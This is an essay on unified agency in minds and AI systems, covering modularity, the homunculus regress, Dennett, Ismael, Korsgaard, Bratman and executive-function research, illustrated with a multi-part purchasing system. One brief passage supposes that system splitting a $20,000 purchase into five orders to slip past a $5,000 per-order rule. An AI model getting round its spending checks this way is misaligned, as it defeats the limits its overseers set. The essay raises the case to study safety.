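# Is an agent run by one controller or put together from parts? Unified agency in minds and in AI systems

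## What does it mean to ask whether an agent has a controller?

Unified agency is the ability of a system with many parts to act as one. A person consists of trillions of cells and a company of many employees, yet people say that the person went home and that the company bought a rival. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about what makes this possible. On one view, there has to be a part in charge that gathers the information, makes the decision and directs the others. On the other view, the parts can produce a single course of action without one in charge, as long as they are connected in the right way. The same disagreement now arises over AI systems that combine several models, tools and programs.

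### The terms

An agent is a system that chooses among actions based on what it registers about the world and what it is aiming at. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) sets out three conditions: an agent has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. His example is someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to get it. These conditions don't require a brain, and List counts firms, courts, animals and some robots as agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts with a broader definition, a being with the capacity to act.

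A module is a part that does a specialised job and exchanges much less information with other parts than it handles inside. A pastry cook in a restaurant kitchen works this way, weighing, folding and timing all evening but telling the other cooks only when a tart is ready. An executive controller is one part that receives the relevant information, decides, and directs the other parts, like a head chef who reads every order and tells each cook what to make.

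Some kitchens run without anyone directing the cooks. Waiters pin order slips to a rail, each cook takes the oldest slip that lists a dish he makes, and a table's food goes out when every dish on its slip is ticked off. The rail, the slips and the rule about ticks form an integration layer, meaning the connections, shared records and rules through which modules combine information and settle on one course of action, with no module in overall command. In theories of the brain, the global workspace (a shared channel whose content reaches many modules at once) is a candidate for this role.

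Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one set of aims and beliefs, at one time and over time. A household that turns up the heating and leaves the windows open is incoherent at one time, while a man who sells his bicycle for $100 on Monday and buys it back for $150 on Friday, having learnt nothing in between, is incoherent over time. Agency does not require perfect coherence, or harmony among the parts. List argues that a group whose members are in deep and lasting conflict still counts as an agent as long as observers need to treat it as one to explain what it does.

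### A purchasing system, built in two ways

An office, for example, might need twenty desk chairs at about $200 each. Its purchasing system has four parts, and each could be a clerk or a program. The planner turns a request into a specification. The searcher finds suppliers and prices. The payer can send money from the office's bank account. The checker compares a proposed order with the purchasing rules, such as a $5,000 limit per order.

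In one version, the planner controls the other parts. It receives the request and tells the searcher what to look for. The searcher returns three offers, only to the planner. The planner picks one, sends it to the checker and, once the checker approves it, tells the payer to pay. The searcher, checker and payer never communicate with each other, and if the planner stops, the others stop too.

In the other version, the same four are equals who all read and write a shared record. The office manager enters the request. The planner sees a request without a specification and adds one. The searcher sees a specification without offers and adds three. The checker marks each offer as allowed or forbidden. The payer's rule is to pay the cheapest allowed offer once and enter the receipt. Nobody gives an order, and what happens next depends only on what the record contains.

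The office gets the same chairs either way. With the planner in command, a single part, the planner, chose the supplier. With the shared record, no part made the choice alone. It resulted from the searcher's offers, the checker's marks and the rule about the cheapest. The dispute about controllers concerns what happens while a system runs, so the person who wrote that rule doesn't count as the controller. She wrote it before anyone asked for chairs and knew nothing about these suppliers.

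### Architecture, metaphysics and safety

Whether an agent has a controller can be a question about architecture, about whether one part of the system makes the decisions. An investigator answers it by tracing which messages each part receives and which parts' outputs change what the others do. The answer may be a matter of degree. If a planner picks a supplier but a checker can block the payment, the planner has less control than it would without the checker. Control may also pass from one part to another as the work proceeds.

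The question can also be metaphysical, asking whether there is a self, or an agent in its own right, over and above the parts. List argues that firms and states are such agents. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations model states the same way. List holds that they could not make sense of the behaviour otherwise. If explaining an entity's behaviour requires ascribing a property to it, that is a provisional reason to think the entity really has the property. The argument does not cover pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or workers on strike, who act together but each decide for themselves. A sceptic will deny that the explanation requires company intentions, and say that these are shorthand for the intentions of managers. The argument is then only as strong as the social science behind it, which is why List calls its conclusion provisional.

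The conclusion is also more modest than the phrase "over and above" suggests. List's project page, *Group agency and social ontology*, describes his joint work with Philip Pettit as giving group agency "individualistic" foundations. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) argues tentatively that group agents lack phenomenal consciousness. On this view, something such as a company can be an agent in its own right without having any experiences of its own.

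The final question, which concerns safety, is whether dividing a system limits what it can do. An office that gives one part the power to search and another the power to pay is presumably set up that way to create such a limit.

An answer to one of these does not settle the others. Even if we know from the architecture that the planner is in command, that does not make it the system's self, because we can then ask what decides inside the planner. Finding an executive controller moves the question about the self down a level without answering it. Marvin Minsky, the AI researcher whose theory of mind appears below, called the idea of a personlike entity deeper inside the person a homunculus, and dismissed it in the *Glossary and Bibliography* of his book as unproductive and paradoxical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who denies that there is a central self, could still accept that some brain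 region directs others.

A system's architecture also doesn't determine whether it is safe. Suppose the office wants 100 chairs, at a cost of $20,000. A planner in command can split the purchase into five orders of twenty chairs, each of which passes the $5,000 rule. With the shared record, the same split can happen without anyone intending it. If no supplier has more than twenty chairs in stock, the searcher enters five offers for five separate orders, the checker allows each, and the payer pays each. Either way, the system spends $20,000 without breaking the $5,000 rule, whether or not it is an agent in its own right.

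The architecture does affect how the office manager should respond. She can halt the commanded version by stopping the planner. The shared-record version has no such part, so she has to freeze the record or cut off the payer's access to the account.

### Where the modular picture comes from

To ask whether one part of an agent makes the decisions, we need an idea of what a part is. Much of the current thinking goes back to Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he observed that complex systems usually consist of subsystems, which have subsystems of their own. He called this arrangement a hierarchy. The word is misleading, because Simon expressly included systems in which no part is subordinate to another. He remarked that even in a firm, the chain of command exists only on paper and the real organisation has many other links.

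Simon uses a parable of two watchmakers to explain why such systems should be common. Each makes watches of 1,000 pieces and is often interrupted by customers telephoning. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, which takes 111 assemblies. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for every piece added, Tempus finishes a watch in 0.99^1000 of his attempts, about 44 in a million, while Hora finishes an assembly in 0.99^10, about nine in ten. Tempus's attempts are therefore roughly 20,000 times less likely to succeed. He also loses about 100 pieces of work per interruption, against Hora's five, so he needs about 4,000 times as long to make a watch (20,000 × 20 ÷ 111). Simon concluded that complex things evolve much faster when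 the intermediate stages are stable, though he did not take the number seriously as an estimate for biology.

Near-decomposability makes the subsystems separate, and Simon illustrated it with heat flow in a building. The building has perfect insulation on the outside, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. The rate of heat flow from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference, r_ij, is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room. It is smaller than some small number ε for neighbours separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles without a common wall. In a table of these rates whose rows and columns list the cubicles room by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal.

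If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles near the average of its own cubicles within several hours, almost independently of the other rooms. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. Each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system behaves in the short run approximately as if the others were absent. In the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough. Simon thought departments in a firm work like the rooms, since colleagues in one department deal with each other more than with outsiders.

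Simon found an exception to near-decomposability in the economy, where consumption has strong links to most other sectors. Consumption doesn't control those sectors, so a part can be widely connected without being a controller. The walls between the rooms also only slow the spread of heat. Near-decomposability likewise concerns how quickly parts affect one another and doesn't guarantee that they never will.

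Simon himself wondered whether the world is hierarchic or whether people fail to notice the parts of it that are not. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a later commentary on his work, calls his account of social systems "significantly incomplete", arguing that he never absorbed the assumptions of complex adaptive systems theory. The objection seems fair for societies, but it doesn't undermine the narrower result about systems that do have weak links between strongly connected groups.

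The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a stricter idea of a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out the nine marks of a module that he listed in his 1983 book of the same name:

- it deals with one subject matter
- it runs whether or not one wants it to
- its intermediate steps are closed to consciousness
- it is fast
- it is informationally encapsulated
- its outputs are simple
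- it has fixed circuitry in the brain
- it breaks down in characteristic ways
- it develops on a characteristic schedule

A module needs most of these features to a fair degree, and encapsulation is close to essential. An encapsulated system cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the process that produces the appearance cannot use what the viewer knows.

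Fodor applied this only to perception and language. He argued that a module could not decide what to believe, because any piece of knowledge may be relevant to any question, and because the support for a belief depends on how it fits with everything else one believes. An encapsulated system has no access to all of that knowledge. So in Fodor's account, the mind has modules for perception and language, and something unencapsulated for forming beliefs. His argument shows that information has to come together, but it does not establish whether an executive controller then directs the other parts.

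The evidence for modules is mixed even in perception. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps report two flashes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no plausible single module that covers both sight and hearing. A brain area once thought to be reserved for faces also responds to cars and birds. Other evidence against Fodor has weakened. Throwing a heavy ball seemed to make a target look farther away, but the effect disappeared when experimenters told people to judge by visual appearance alone. Later writers loosened the definition of a module. Peter Carruthers dropped strict encapsulation, and Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, require only that a module be functionally specialised. The looser definition makes it easier to hold that the whole mind is modular, but the claim then rules out less.

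Minsky came to the subject from robotics. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* that Minsky and Seymour Papert worked at MIT in the late 1960s on a robot that copied structures made of children's blocks, and found that no single method worked well by itself. This went against the prevailing advice in AI. In 1962 Allen Newell had written that a problem solver should be "a single personality" that carries one context with it wherever it goes. Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) proposed building a mind from many small parts, "each mindless by itself" (*Prologue*).

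*The World of Blocks*, an early section of Minsky's book, uses the example of a child building a tower. A part named Builder calls on Add, which depends on smaller parts such as Find and Get, and at the bottom there are only switches that turn each other on and off. None of the parts may itself be intelligent, or the theory would be like the fraudulent chess machine with a person hidden inside. Minsky does allow temporary control, since Builder is "in control" while the tower goes up. But in the section *One Self or Many?*, he rejects the idea of a permanent ruler who does the wanting and choosing for the whole mind. His theory remains more a proposal than a result because, as Singh notes, few people have tried to implement much of it.

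Minsky uses "agent" for a part simple enough to understand and "agency" for an assembly of parts considered by what it can accomplish, so his "agency" is closer to what List calls an agent. Minsky was not consistent about this, and in a later remark that Singh quotes, he uses the two words nearly the other way round.

The payer in the purchasing system shows how much the three notions differ. For Simon, it is a subsystem if it interacts little with the other parts compared with the activity inside it, such as logins, confirmations and bookkeeping. Fodor would ask what information it can consult. It is encapsulated if it can consult only the planner's instruction, but not if it can draw on the whole shared record, even if its job is the same in both cases. For Minsky, the payer is much too capable to be an elementary part and should be divided until each piece does no more than, say, compare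 two numbers. The definition of a module given earlier is closest to Simon's but also requires a specialised job. The payer can meet that definition in both versions of the system, so the presence of modules does not show whether one of them is in charge.

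## Does acting as one agent require a central self?

Most people would say that some part of them is in charge. When a woman decides to get up from her chair, it is natural to think that something inside her, her self, takes in information from her senses, makes the decision and sends orders to her legs. If that were what acting is, every agent would need an executive controller, and the shared-record version of the purchasing system could not be an agent.

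### The homunculus regress

A controller of this sort is what Minsky called a homunculus, and the standard objection is that it leads to a regress:

1. A system acts only if a part inside it takes in information, decides and directs the other parts.
2. Taking in information, deciding and directing amount to acting, so that part acts too.
3. By the first step, that part must contain a further part that takes in information, decides and directs.
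4. The further part also acts, so it must contain another, and so on without end.

Nobody has infinitely many deciders in their head, so the series must stop somewhere. Suppose it stops at the third. The third decider then acts without a decider inside it, so the first step is false. Acting doesn't require an inner decider, and the woman in the chair may have acted without one too.

The regress rules out explaining a system's agency by an agent inside it, but it doesn't rule out a system taking orders from such an agent. An army takes orders from a general, and this causes no regress as long as we don't explain how the general acts by appealing to another general.

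It also allows for a central mechanism that is not itself an agent. Suppose the planner in the purchasing system is a short program that sorts the offers by price and sends the top one to the checker. The planner is still an executive controller because it directs the other parts, but it chooses an offer by comparing prices, which requires no decider inside it.

Bianchi (2025) writes in *On Action and Integration* that most researchers rejected the idea of a central executive system in the mind until about twenty years ago, partly because they took it for a homunculus. Bianchi sides with the philosopher Denis Buehler, who replies that the executive system lacks the capacities that researchers use it to explain in the whole person. We can therefore test a theory by checking whether its executive system has the capacity it is meant to explain. A theory that explains how people weigh reasons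 by positing a module that weighs reasons explains nothing, because the module's own weighing would need the same explanation. This regress doesn't arise if the module instead keeps a few items in memory and suppresses distractions, though such a theory may still be false.

### Dennett's termite colony

Dennett's doubts about the self extend beyond the regress to whether the brain has a central mechanism. In a 1998 passage quoted in *Saving the Baby* (2006), by the philosopher Jenann Ismael, Dennett and Nicholas Humphrey compare the brain to a termite colony. The colony builds elaborate mounds, gets to know its territory, and sends out foragers and raiding parties. No termite has a plan for the colony, though its behavior looks planned. Each termite only does the work of its caste and reacts to the termites around it. Dennett and Humphrey think that most systems that seem to have a controller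 are like this, with "lots of subsystems doing their own thing without any central supervision".

In that case the self is a useful fiction. Saying that a colony is raiding its neighbours is far easier than describing what each of several thousand insects is doing, and it still roughly predicts what will happen. Talking about a person's inner "I" saves work in the same way. According to Dennett, the brain also applies this fiction to itself. A collection of processes that he calls the Joycean Machine, after James Joyce's interior monologues, composes a running first-person story in which "I" see, think and decide. Ismael compares mistaking this story for the source of behaviour to mistaking an engine's smoke for its power.

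Ismael's *On Being Some-One* also quotes Dennett's joke about looking for the self. On his first visit to London, Dennett followed a sign marked "Subway", expecting trains, and came out on the other side of the street. He thought a search for the self goes much the same way, in through the eye, round and round the cortex, and out along a motor nerve.

The termites show that behaviour can be organised without a controller. The brain could still have one, since it might organise its behaviour differently from a colony.

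### A ship that steers by a map

Ismael agrees that the brain has no inner stage on which a person's experiences play out, and that many parts of it cooperate in composing the first-person story. But she disputes that the story does nothing. Her example, a ship that steers by a map, is one Dennett had suggested, not quite seriously, as a model of self-representation. By the ship she means everything on board, including the crew, instruments and computers.

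The ship navigates in cycles. The crew take sightings and read instruments, and a chain of calculations turns these into a position on a map. An officer compares the position with the destination, weighs the possible routes and chooses a heading and speed. The crew adjust the rudder and engines to match, the ship moves, and they take new readings.

Ismael then removes the people. The crew could be automata that carry out commands without understanding them or knowing where the ship is. A computer could replace the officer and do the comparing and weighing. Even the screen that shows the map is unnecessary, since it only serves onlookers. The ship would still reach port with no person on board to steer it, because a representation of its own position guides its movements.

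In her view people steer by a self-centred map too, but theirs also covers time, causes, their own thoughts and their personal histories. The record of the past is useful for making decisions, since only someone who remembers making a promise can set out to keep it. She compares this stream of information to the chief executive of a vast and mostly self-regulating bureaucracy, who knows little about daily operations but sets long-term goals, tracks progress and nudges the work along.

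She compares three kinds of system. In a self-organising system, such as a termite colony, information from each source goes straight to its own motor system, and any order results from the combined activity of these separate loops. In a navigating system, information from every source goes onto one map, passes through deliberation and only then reaches the muscles. Dennett's model, as she reconstructs it, is a hybrid in which information goes onto a map and through deliberation, but the result is only speech, while other subsystems move the body.

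She objects that the hybrid makes little biological sense. Machinery for composing a self-portrait takes a lot of resources, and such machinery doesn't ordinarily evolve unless it brings a benefit. A navigating system does benefit from it, because it can respond to the same stimulus differently depending on where it is and what it has stored. A ship without a map can turn away from a rock that its instruments detect. With a map, it can also avoid open water that looks safe but where an earlier crew found a sandbank.

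A self-portrait takes resources to maintain, but this is weaker evidence that it guides behavior than it seems. A self-portrait that produced only talk might still be worth maintaining if it made its owner easier to trust or more persuasive, and Dennett does think that people tell their story to others. Changing the self-portrait and watching what follows would be a better way to decide between the two models. Suppose someone moves the ship's marker five miles west on the map and leaves the instruments alone. A navigating ship changes course until the next sighting corrects the error. A ship of Dennett's kind reports the wrong position but keeps its course. The example shows only that navigating systems are possible. Whether people are such systems depends on what happens to their behavior when their self-descriptions change.

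In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, Rupert uses a similar standard to decide whether there is a self. He argues that cognitive scientists model measurable data and don't need a separate "personal level" of reality, known by introspection or common sense, where selves would be found. If there is a self, it will be a component of the best models, with roughly the role people ordinarily give it. Ismael's map would qualify if psychologists needed it to predict what people do.

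Dennett does not always disagree with Ismael. She finds passages in his *Consciousness Explained* and *Freedom Evolves* in which the Joycean Machine has a substantial role. In one, it settles disputes between subsystems and lets people work out policies well in advance, and he calls it a control centre. She admits she doesn't know how to reconcile this with his termite analogy.

### Is the map a controller or an integration layer?

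A map only holds information, though Ismael describes it as a locus of both information and control, which makes it sound like an executive controller. On the ship with an officer, the officer receives the information, decides and directs the crew, so he is the executive controller and the map is a record he uses. When a computer takes over, the computer and the map together form one part that does all three things, so that part is also an executive controller, though not a person.

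The ship could also do without either. The helmsman, the engineer and the lookout could all see the same map and each follow a rule for his own station. For example, the helmsman could turn towards the next mark on the route, and the engineer could slow down wherever the charted depth is less than ten metres. Nobody would set the heading and the speed together, but both would still depend on a representation of where the ship is, with the map and the rules forming an integration layer.

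Ismael's account of unity fits agents with or without a central controller. A system has synthetic unity when it puts information from different sources into a common frame, as detectives do when they fit several witnesses' stories into one timeline. It has univocity when it turns many conflicting voices into one, as a referendum does. It has dynamical unity when its parts act under the command of that one voice. Even dynamical unity, the only one of the three that sounds like the work of a controller, can exist with nobody in charge. In one of her examples, a committee agrees on a plan and disbands, and each member then carries out a share of it. In *On Being Some-One*, Ismael allows for companies whose board manages every detail and for others whose branches occasionally check in for gentle guidance.

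Ismael's account therefore requires information to come together and affect behaviour, but it doesn't require a single part to make the decisions. Fodor's argument about belief also concluded that information must come together. Ismael adds that the shared record should describe the system itself. In the purchasing system, a purchase of 100 chairs got past the $5,000 limit as five orders, despite the shared record. If the record also included what the system had already spent on chairs, and the limit applied to the total, the second order would fail. The system's record of its own spending would then affect what it buys, without any part being in command.

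### Which of the body's doings are the person's own?

If a person can act without an inner self, something else must make walking across a room her action when her heartbeat is not. For Ismael, the difference is that deliberation can take control of the walking. The philosopher John Hyman, whose theory Bianchi discusses, requires less. He regards a human being as a highly integrated colony of cells. An action belongs to the whole human when it results from the cognitive and motor systems working together, and no single part has to represent the rest. Spinning a web is likewise the spider's action because its sensory and motor systems work together to do it.

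Bianchi objects that someone who does a sum in her head is acting, even though her motor system may have no part in it. Bianchi also argues that if Hyman dropped the motor system from his condition, far too much would count as action. Cognitive systems also cooperate when the brain combines separate features into the perception of one object, or when an insult upsets someone, but neither is something the person does.

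He solves this by requiring that the executive system do the integrating. He defines this system as a collection of processes, many of them unconscious, that keep information in working memory, suppress distractions and activate the abilities a task requires. When someone looks for a robin, these processes hold an image of a robin in memory, help direct the eyes and screen out irrelevant noises. They do not make the heart beat or the pupils widen.

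This restores a centre to human action, but a modest one. Bianchi does not identify the executive system with a self or a will, and he leaves open how hierarchical it is. If its processes had no common direction, they would form an integration layer rather than an executive controller. He also does not think that every agent needs such a system. An anarchist commune or a self-managed company may have no executive part, and if such groups act, their actions need a different explanation.

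Bianchi's criterion is less secure than his examples suggest, even for people. He argues that a boxer who ducks a punch relies on the executive system, because he has to keep his opponent in view and suppress the reflex to close his eyes. But a pedestrian who ducks a ball she barely saw coming may have done neither.

### One body, one decision

These theories explain agents' behaviour from the outside, by what produces it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts instead from the position of someone who has to decide what to do. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she replies to Derek Parfit, who had argued that a person's existence consists in nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of connected events. She argues that even if no deeper self holds these together, people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent.

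One reason people must act as unified agents is that they have only one body. Suppose the two halves of a brain disagree about what to do and each sends its own orders to the limbs. Neither half will get anything done until they agree. Something close to this can happen in patients after surgery to disconnect the hemispheres. The other reason is how deliberation seems to the person doing it. When her desires conflict, she sees herself as choosing between them for reasons, as if she were something over and above them, and she identifies with the principle by which she chooses. It seems this way to her even though the strongest desire may simply win.

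Unity over time has a similar basis. Careers and friendships take years, and even exercising for one's health makes sense only if a later self will benefit. Korsgaard therefore reverses the usual order of explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

A single body can follow only one course of movement at a time, but that doesn't require a single chooser. A rowing boat with one rudder goes one way at a time whether a captain sets the course, the crew vote on it, or the strongest rower gets his way. So this part of the argument is compatible with both an executive controller and an integration layer. It also doesn't apply to systems that lack a single body. For example, the purchasing system could pay two suppliers for the same chairs unless a rule prevented it.

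Parfit could reply that Korsgaard has conceded his point. If unity is only a means of coordinating action, it isn't deep, and groups could have it too. Korsgaard accepts that they can, and says that agents come in different sizes. A nation is a population with a shared history, and it becomes a state by adopting procedures for resolving conflicts and giving certain decisions authority. The state is not an additional entity underlying the nation. But the practical need for unity can be overwhelming, and psychological functions that share a body need it even more than people who share a territory do.

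Korsgaard also uses the comparison with a state in her theory of action. *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard, 2008) contrasts two models of the soul. In the combat model, which she attributes to Hume, reason and passion are independent forces that struggle for control. In the constitutional model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, appetite makes proposals and reason approves or rejects them.

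Garnett (2011), reviewing Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, explains the idea with an example from politics. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, that is one person's opinion, but if the foreign minister demands it, Canada has demanded it, because Canada's constitution gives the minister that role. Similarly, a desire that bypasses reflection is only a force at work in a person, but the person herself acts when her reason has approved the desire. On this view, reason is not a homunculus, because its authority comes from its role in the person's constitution.

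Garnett shows, however, that a regress can return at a different point. Korsgaard thinks an agent must identify with a principle, because a desire is only one more force in the agent, even if it is a desire about which desires to act on. The agent can always step back from it and ask whether to endorse it. But the agent can also step back from a principle, and then needs another principle to judge it by. Korsgaard replies that some principles need no further support, because following them is part of what acting is. Garnett objects that Korsgaard's argument was meant to prove this, so she cannot assume it. He thinks that in practice people escape the regress when they stop reflecting and act on whatever they identify with at that moment.

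Garnett also doubts that agents need as much unity as Korsgaard requires. Her example of a disunified person is Jeremy, a student who leaves his desk for a walk, cuts the walk short to look for a book in a shop, leaves without finding it to have a beer with a friend, and goes home with a headache before the beer arrives. But Jeremy follows the principle of doing whatever he most wants at the time, and Garnett points out that a person of excellent character could have the same evening through bad luck.

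Korsgaard can answer that action comes in degrees, so Jeremy's defective actions are still actions, just as a bad house is still a house. Garnett responds that she has moved from asking whether someone has a constitution to asking how good it is. That distinction seems sound, and it leaves Korsgaard with a defensible minimum condition. A system acts as a whole if it has a procedure for determining which of its parts' proposals count as its decision. The shared-record purchasing system has such a procedure, which is to buy the cheapest allowed offer.

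### Plans that bind and commitments that groups can make

Jeremy's decisions didn't last. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman explains what lasting decisions do for an agent. He argues that an intention is more than a strong desire. A woman who intends in March to cycle to Vienna in July has settled the matter. She stops considering whether to go, looks for the means, and rejects options that conflict with the trip. Her plan is partial, and she fills in the details as July approaches. It has to be consistent with her beliefs and other plans, come to include the necessary means, and be reasonably stable.

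In later work Bratman uses plans to explain how an agent stays unified over time. An intention formed in March refers to a ride in July, and the ride carries out the intention, so the plan links the two somewhat as Locke thought memory links a person to her past. Some plans are policies about one's own motives, such as never treating anger as a reason. Bratman holds that such a policy shows where the person stands because it organises her thinking over the years, so he does not need to posit a self inside her that has endorsed it.

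But it isn't obvious why a plan made in March should give someone a reason to act in July. If cycling is still the best thing to do, the woman has reason to go even if she never planned to. If it isn't, going looks stubborn. A foolish decision surely cannot create a reason to carry it out, and Bratman agrees. He originally defended keeping to other plans on the grounds that people have limited time and information, and do better in the long run if they don't reopen settled questions without cause. In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), he adds that people who drop their plans too easily fail to govern their own lives over time, so those who want to govern their lives have a reason to stick to their plans. This reply doesn't work for people who lack that desire. Jeremy may be one of them, and he is still an agent, if an ineffective one.

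In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), Carol Rovane argues that even the boundaries of an agent depend on commitment. She analyses a person as a set of thoughts, wishes and intentions related closely enough to make coordinated activity possible. The set must include a commitment to projects that need such coordination. This commits the person to rational unity across the whole set, which means resolving contradictions, ranking aims and acting on the overall result.

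On this view, the set need not coincide with one human being. For example, two bakers could pool all their beliefs and desires about their shop and reason from them, which would make the shop one agent with two bodies. A single human being could also contain several agents if she pursued separate projects and never weighed them against one another.

This looks circular, because if the agent makes the commitment, it seems the agent must exist before the commitment that creates it. On Rovane's analysis, however, the commitment is one of the attitudes in the set, and nobody has to make it from outside. In the bakery, the commitment grows out of the two bakers' thinking, and the joint agent exists once the commitment guides what they do. It is harder to see how the first such commitment arises in a child, who contains no smaller agents to supply it. In that case, the account has to rely on attitudes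 that appear before anyone has unified them.

Rovane can accept the objection that the shop cannot feel a baker's toothache, because she ties agency to a point of view from which to reason, not to a stream of experience. But a group committed to unity can still fail to achieve it, and groups that decide by vote run into well-known paradoxes.

### Governance without unity

*The Mind as an Operating System*, a poster abstract for a 2026 conference on philosophy and psychology in Utrecht, proposes that coherent agency needs governance rather than psychological unity. On this account, the mind contains subsystems for functions such as emotion, vigilance, norm enforcement and storytelling, each with its own priorities and access to information. The abstract compares the self to a computer's operating system, which schedules applications, controls what they can access and has policies for resolving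 conflicts between them, but doesn't do their work. Likewise, the self regulates how the subsystems compete and cooperate but doesn't produce motives. The feeling of being one continuous "I" results from successful governance and isn't a condition for it.

So far this is close to Korsgaard, who also holds that a constitution brings about unity. The abstract's criticism that classical accounts presuppose a single subject or executive centre does not apply to her or to Bratman. Its more original claim is that the gravest failure of agency is capture, rather than fragmentation. Capture happens when a pattern that someone absorbed from his parents or his culture, or built up as a defence, takes over the "executive position" and shuts out what the abstract calls the affective core. The example is a high-functioning man who systematically harms others, tells an irreproachable story about his life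 and feels no distress. On this account, his decisions are not his own, even though he is coherent and feels authentic to himself.

The abstract distinguishes sovereign, unstable and colonised regimes. It predicts that people under the same regime will share a neural and behavioural signature even if their psychiatric diagnoses differ, and that people with the same diagnosis but different regimes will have different signatures. It reports no data, and testing the prediction would require an independent way to identify a person's regime. Researchers could not rely on the person's coherence or sense of authenticity, because the account allows someone under a colonised regime to have both.

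It is also hard to say who loses control in a case of capture. If the self is whatever regime governs the subsystems, then the captured man's regime is his self, and it has displaced nobody. To call his decisions someone else's, a defender of the account has to treat the affective core as the real subject, which comes close to positing a central self. The executive position is less of a problem, because it is a role that different patterns can fill and not a homunculus. But whichever pattern fills it governs the other subsystems, so there is still a place for the executive centre that the account was meant to replace.

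## Does the human brain have a central executive?

Bianchi's account of action requires the brain to have an executive system, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether it does. The homunculus regress doesn't settle this, because a simpler part could still direct the rest.

### Two models with a supervisor

In the 1980s, the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice tried to explain both self-control and the mistakes people make when it lapses, such as driving toward the office on a Saturday when they meant to go to the shops. In their model, the brain stores familiar activities like driving to work as routines that sights and sounds can trigger. When several routines are triggered at once, they suppress each other until the strongest takes over. This process needs no supervision and accounts for most of what people do in a day.

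Another part, the supervisory attentional system, acts when routines aren't enough, such as when a situation is new or dangerous, or when the right action means resisting a habit. It strengthens one routine or weakens another, but the routines still compete, and it doesn't move the muscles itself. The man drove towards his office because he was thinking about something else, and nothing held the stronger routine back. The supervisory system has less power than the planner that controlled the purchasing system, since it can only influence which of the other parts wins.

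The central executive is part of Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, the system that keeps information in mind while a person uses it. One store holds speech sounds, such as a telephone number that someone is repeating, and another holds images, such as the layout of a room. The central executive controls both stores and divides attention when a person does two things at once.

Baddeley could explain a good deal about the stores. For instance, people remember fewer words if the words take longer to pronounce, which suggests that the speech store relies on silent repetition. He had no comparable account of the executive, to which he had assigned whatever the stores couldn't do, and he admitted that it was a homunculus. He defended it as a placeholder for a collection of unexplained jobs, which researchers could explain one at a time until they no longer needed the homunculus. In 1986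 he suggested Norman and Shallice's supervisory system as a possible account of how the executive worked.

### Three abilities instead of one

If a single mechanism did all the executive's jobs, people whose mechanism works well should be good at all of them. Early studies found only weak correlations between different tests of executive ability, usually .40 or less on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are weak evidence against a single mechanism, because every such test also requires something else, such as reading or spatial skill, and a test on which people's scores fluctuate from day to day can't correlate strongly with anything.

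Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, got round this by giving 137 students nine fairly simple tasks, three for each of three abilities:

- Shifting is the ability to switch between tasks. In one test, students added 3 to every number on a list, subtracted 3 from every number on another, and alternated between the two on a third. The extra time the third list took was the cost of shifting.
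- Updating is the ability to replace old information in memory with new. Students saw fifteen words one by one and had to remember, say, the latest metal, the latest country and the latest relative.
- Inhibition is the ability to hold back an automatic response. In the Stroop task, students named the colour of the ink in which a word was printed, even if the word was the name of another colour.

The researchers then estimated what the three tasks for each ability had in common, which filters out much of what is peculiar to a single task. Measured this way, updating and inhibition correlated at .63, updating and shifting at .56, and shifting and inhibition at .42. A statistical model with three correlated abilities fitted the scores significantly better than a model with one general ability or a model with three unrelated abilities.

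Miyake and colleagues also tested which of the three abilities predicted performance on more complex tasks. Shifting predicted performance on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Inhibition predicted how well students solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs and pegs. But none of the three predicted how well students did two tasks at once. This is a problem for replacing the central executive with these three abilities, because coordinating two tasks was one of the main functions Baddeley gave the executive. The researchers warn against reading too much into a null result and suggest that coordinating tasks may be a separate ability.

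It is also uncertain whether there are three separate abilities. *The unity and diversity of executive functions* (Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues, 2018) reviewed later studies of this kind and found that they supported inconsistent models, some with only one factor. Sambol, Suleyman and colleagues suggest that the three abilities may instead be skills at particular kinds of test. In the original study, all the shifting tasks measured time and all the updating tasks measured accuracy. Miyake and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that the inhibition tasks used both measures and still correlated with one another.

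Even if the three abilities are real, they don't show how many controllers a brain has, because the study compared people, not parts of the brain. A single part can be good at one job and bad at another, and separate parts can do well or badly together, for example when lack of sleep impairs them all. The study is therefore good evidence against a single quantity of executive strength that people have more or less of, but much weaker evidence against a single executive.

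### From one homunculus to several

The same year, in *Control of cognitive processes*, Monsell and Driver (2000) called on psychologists to get rid of the homunculus altogether. Their slogan was "Dissolve, deconstruct, or fractionate, the executive! Let a hundred idiots flourish!" The idiots are processes too basic to need any intelligence, much like the mindless parts in Minsky's theory.

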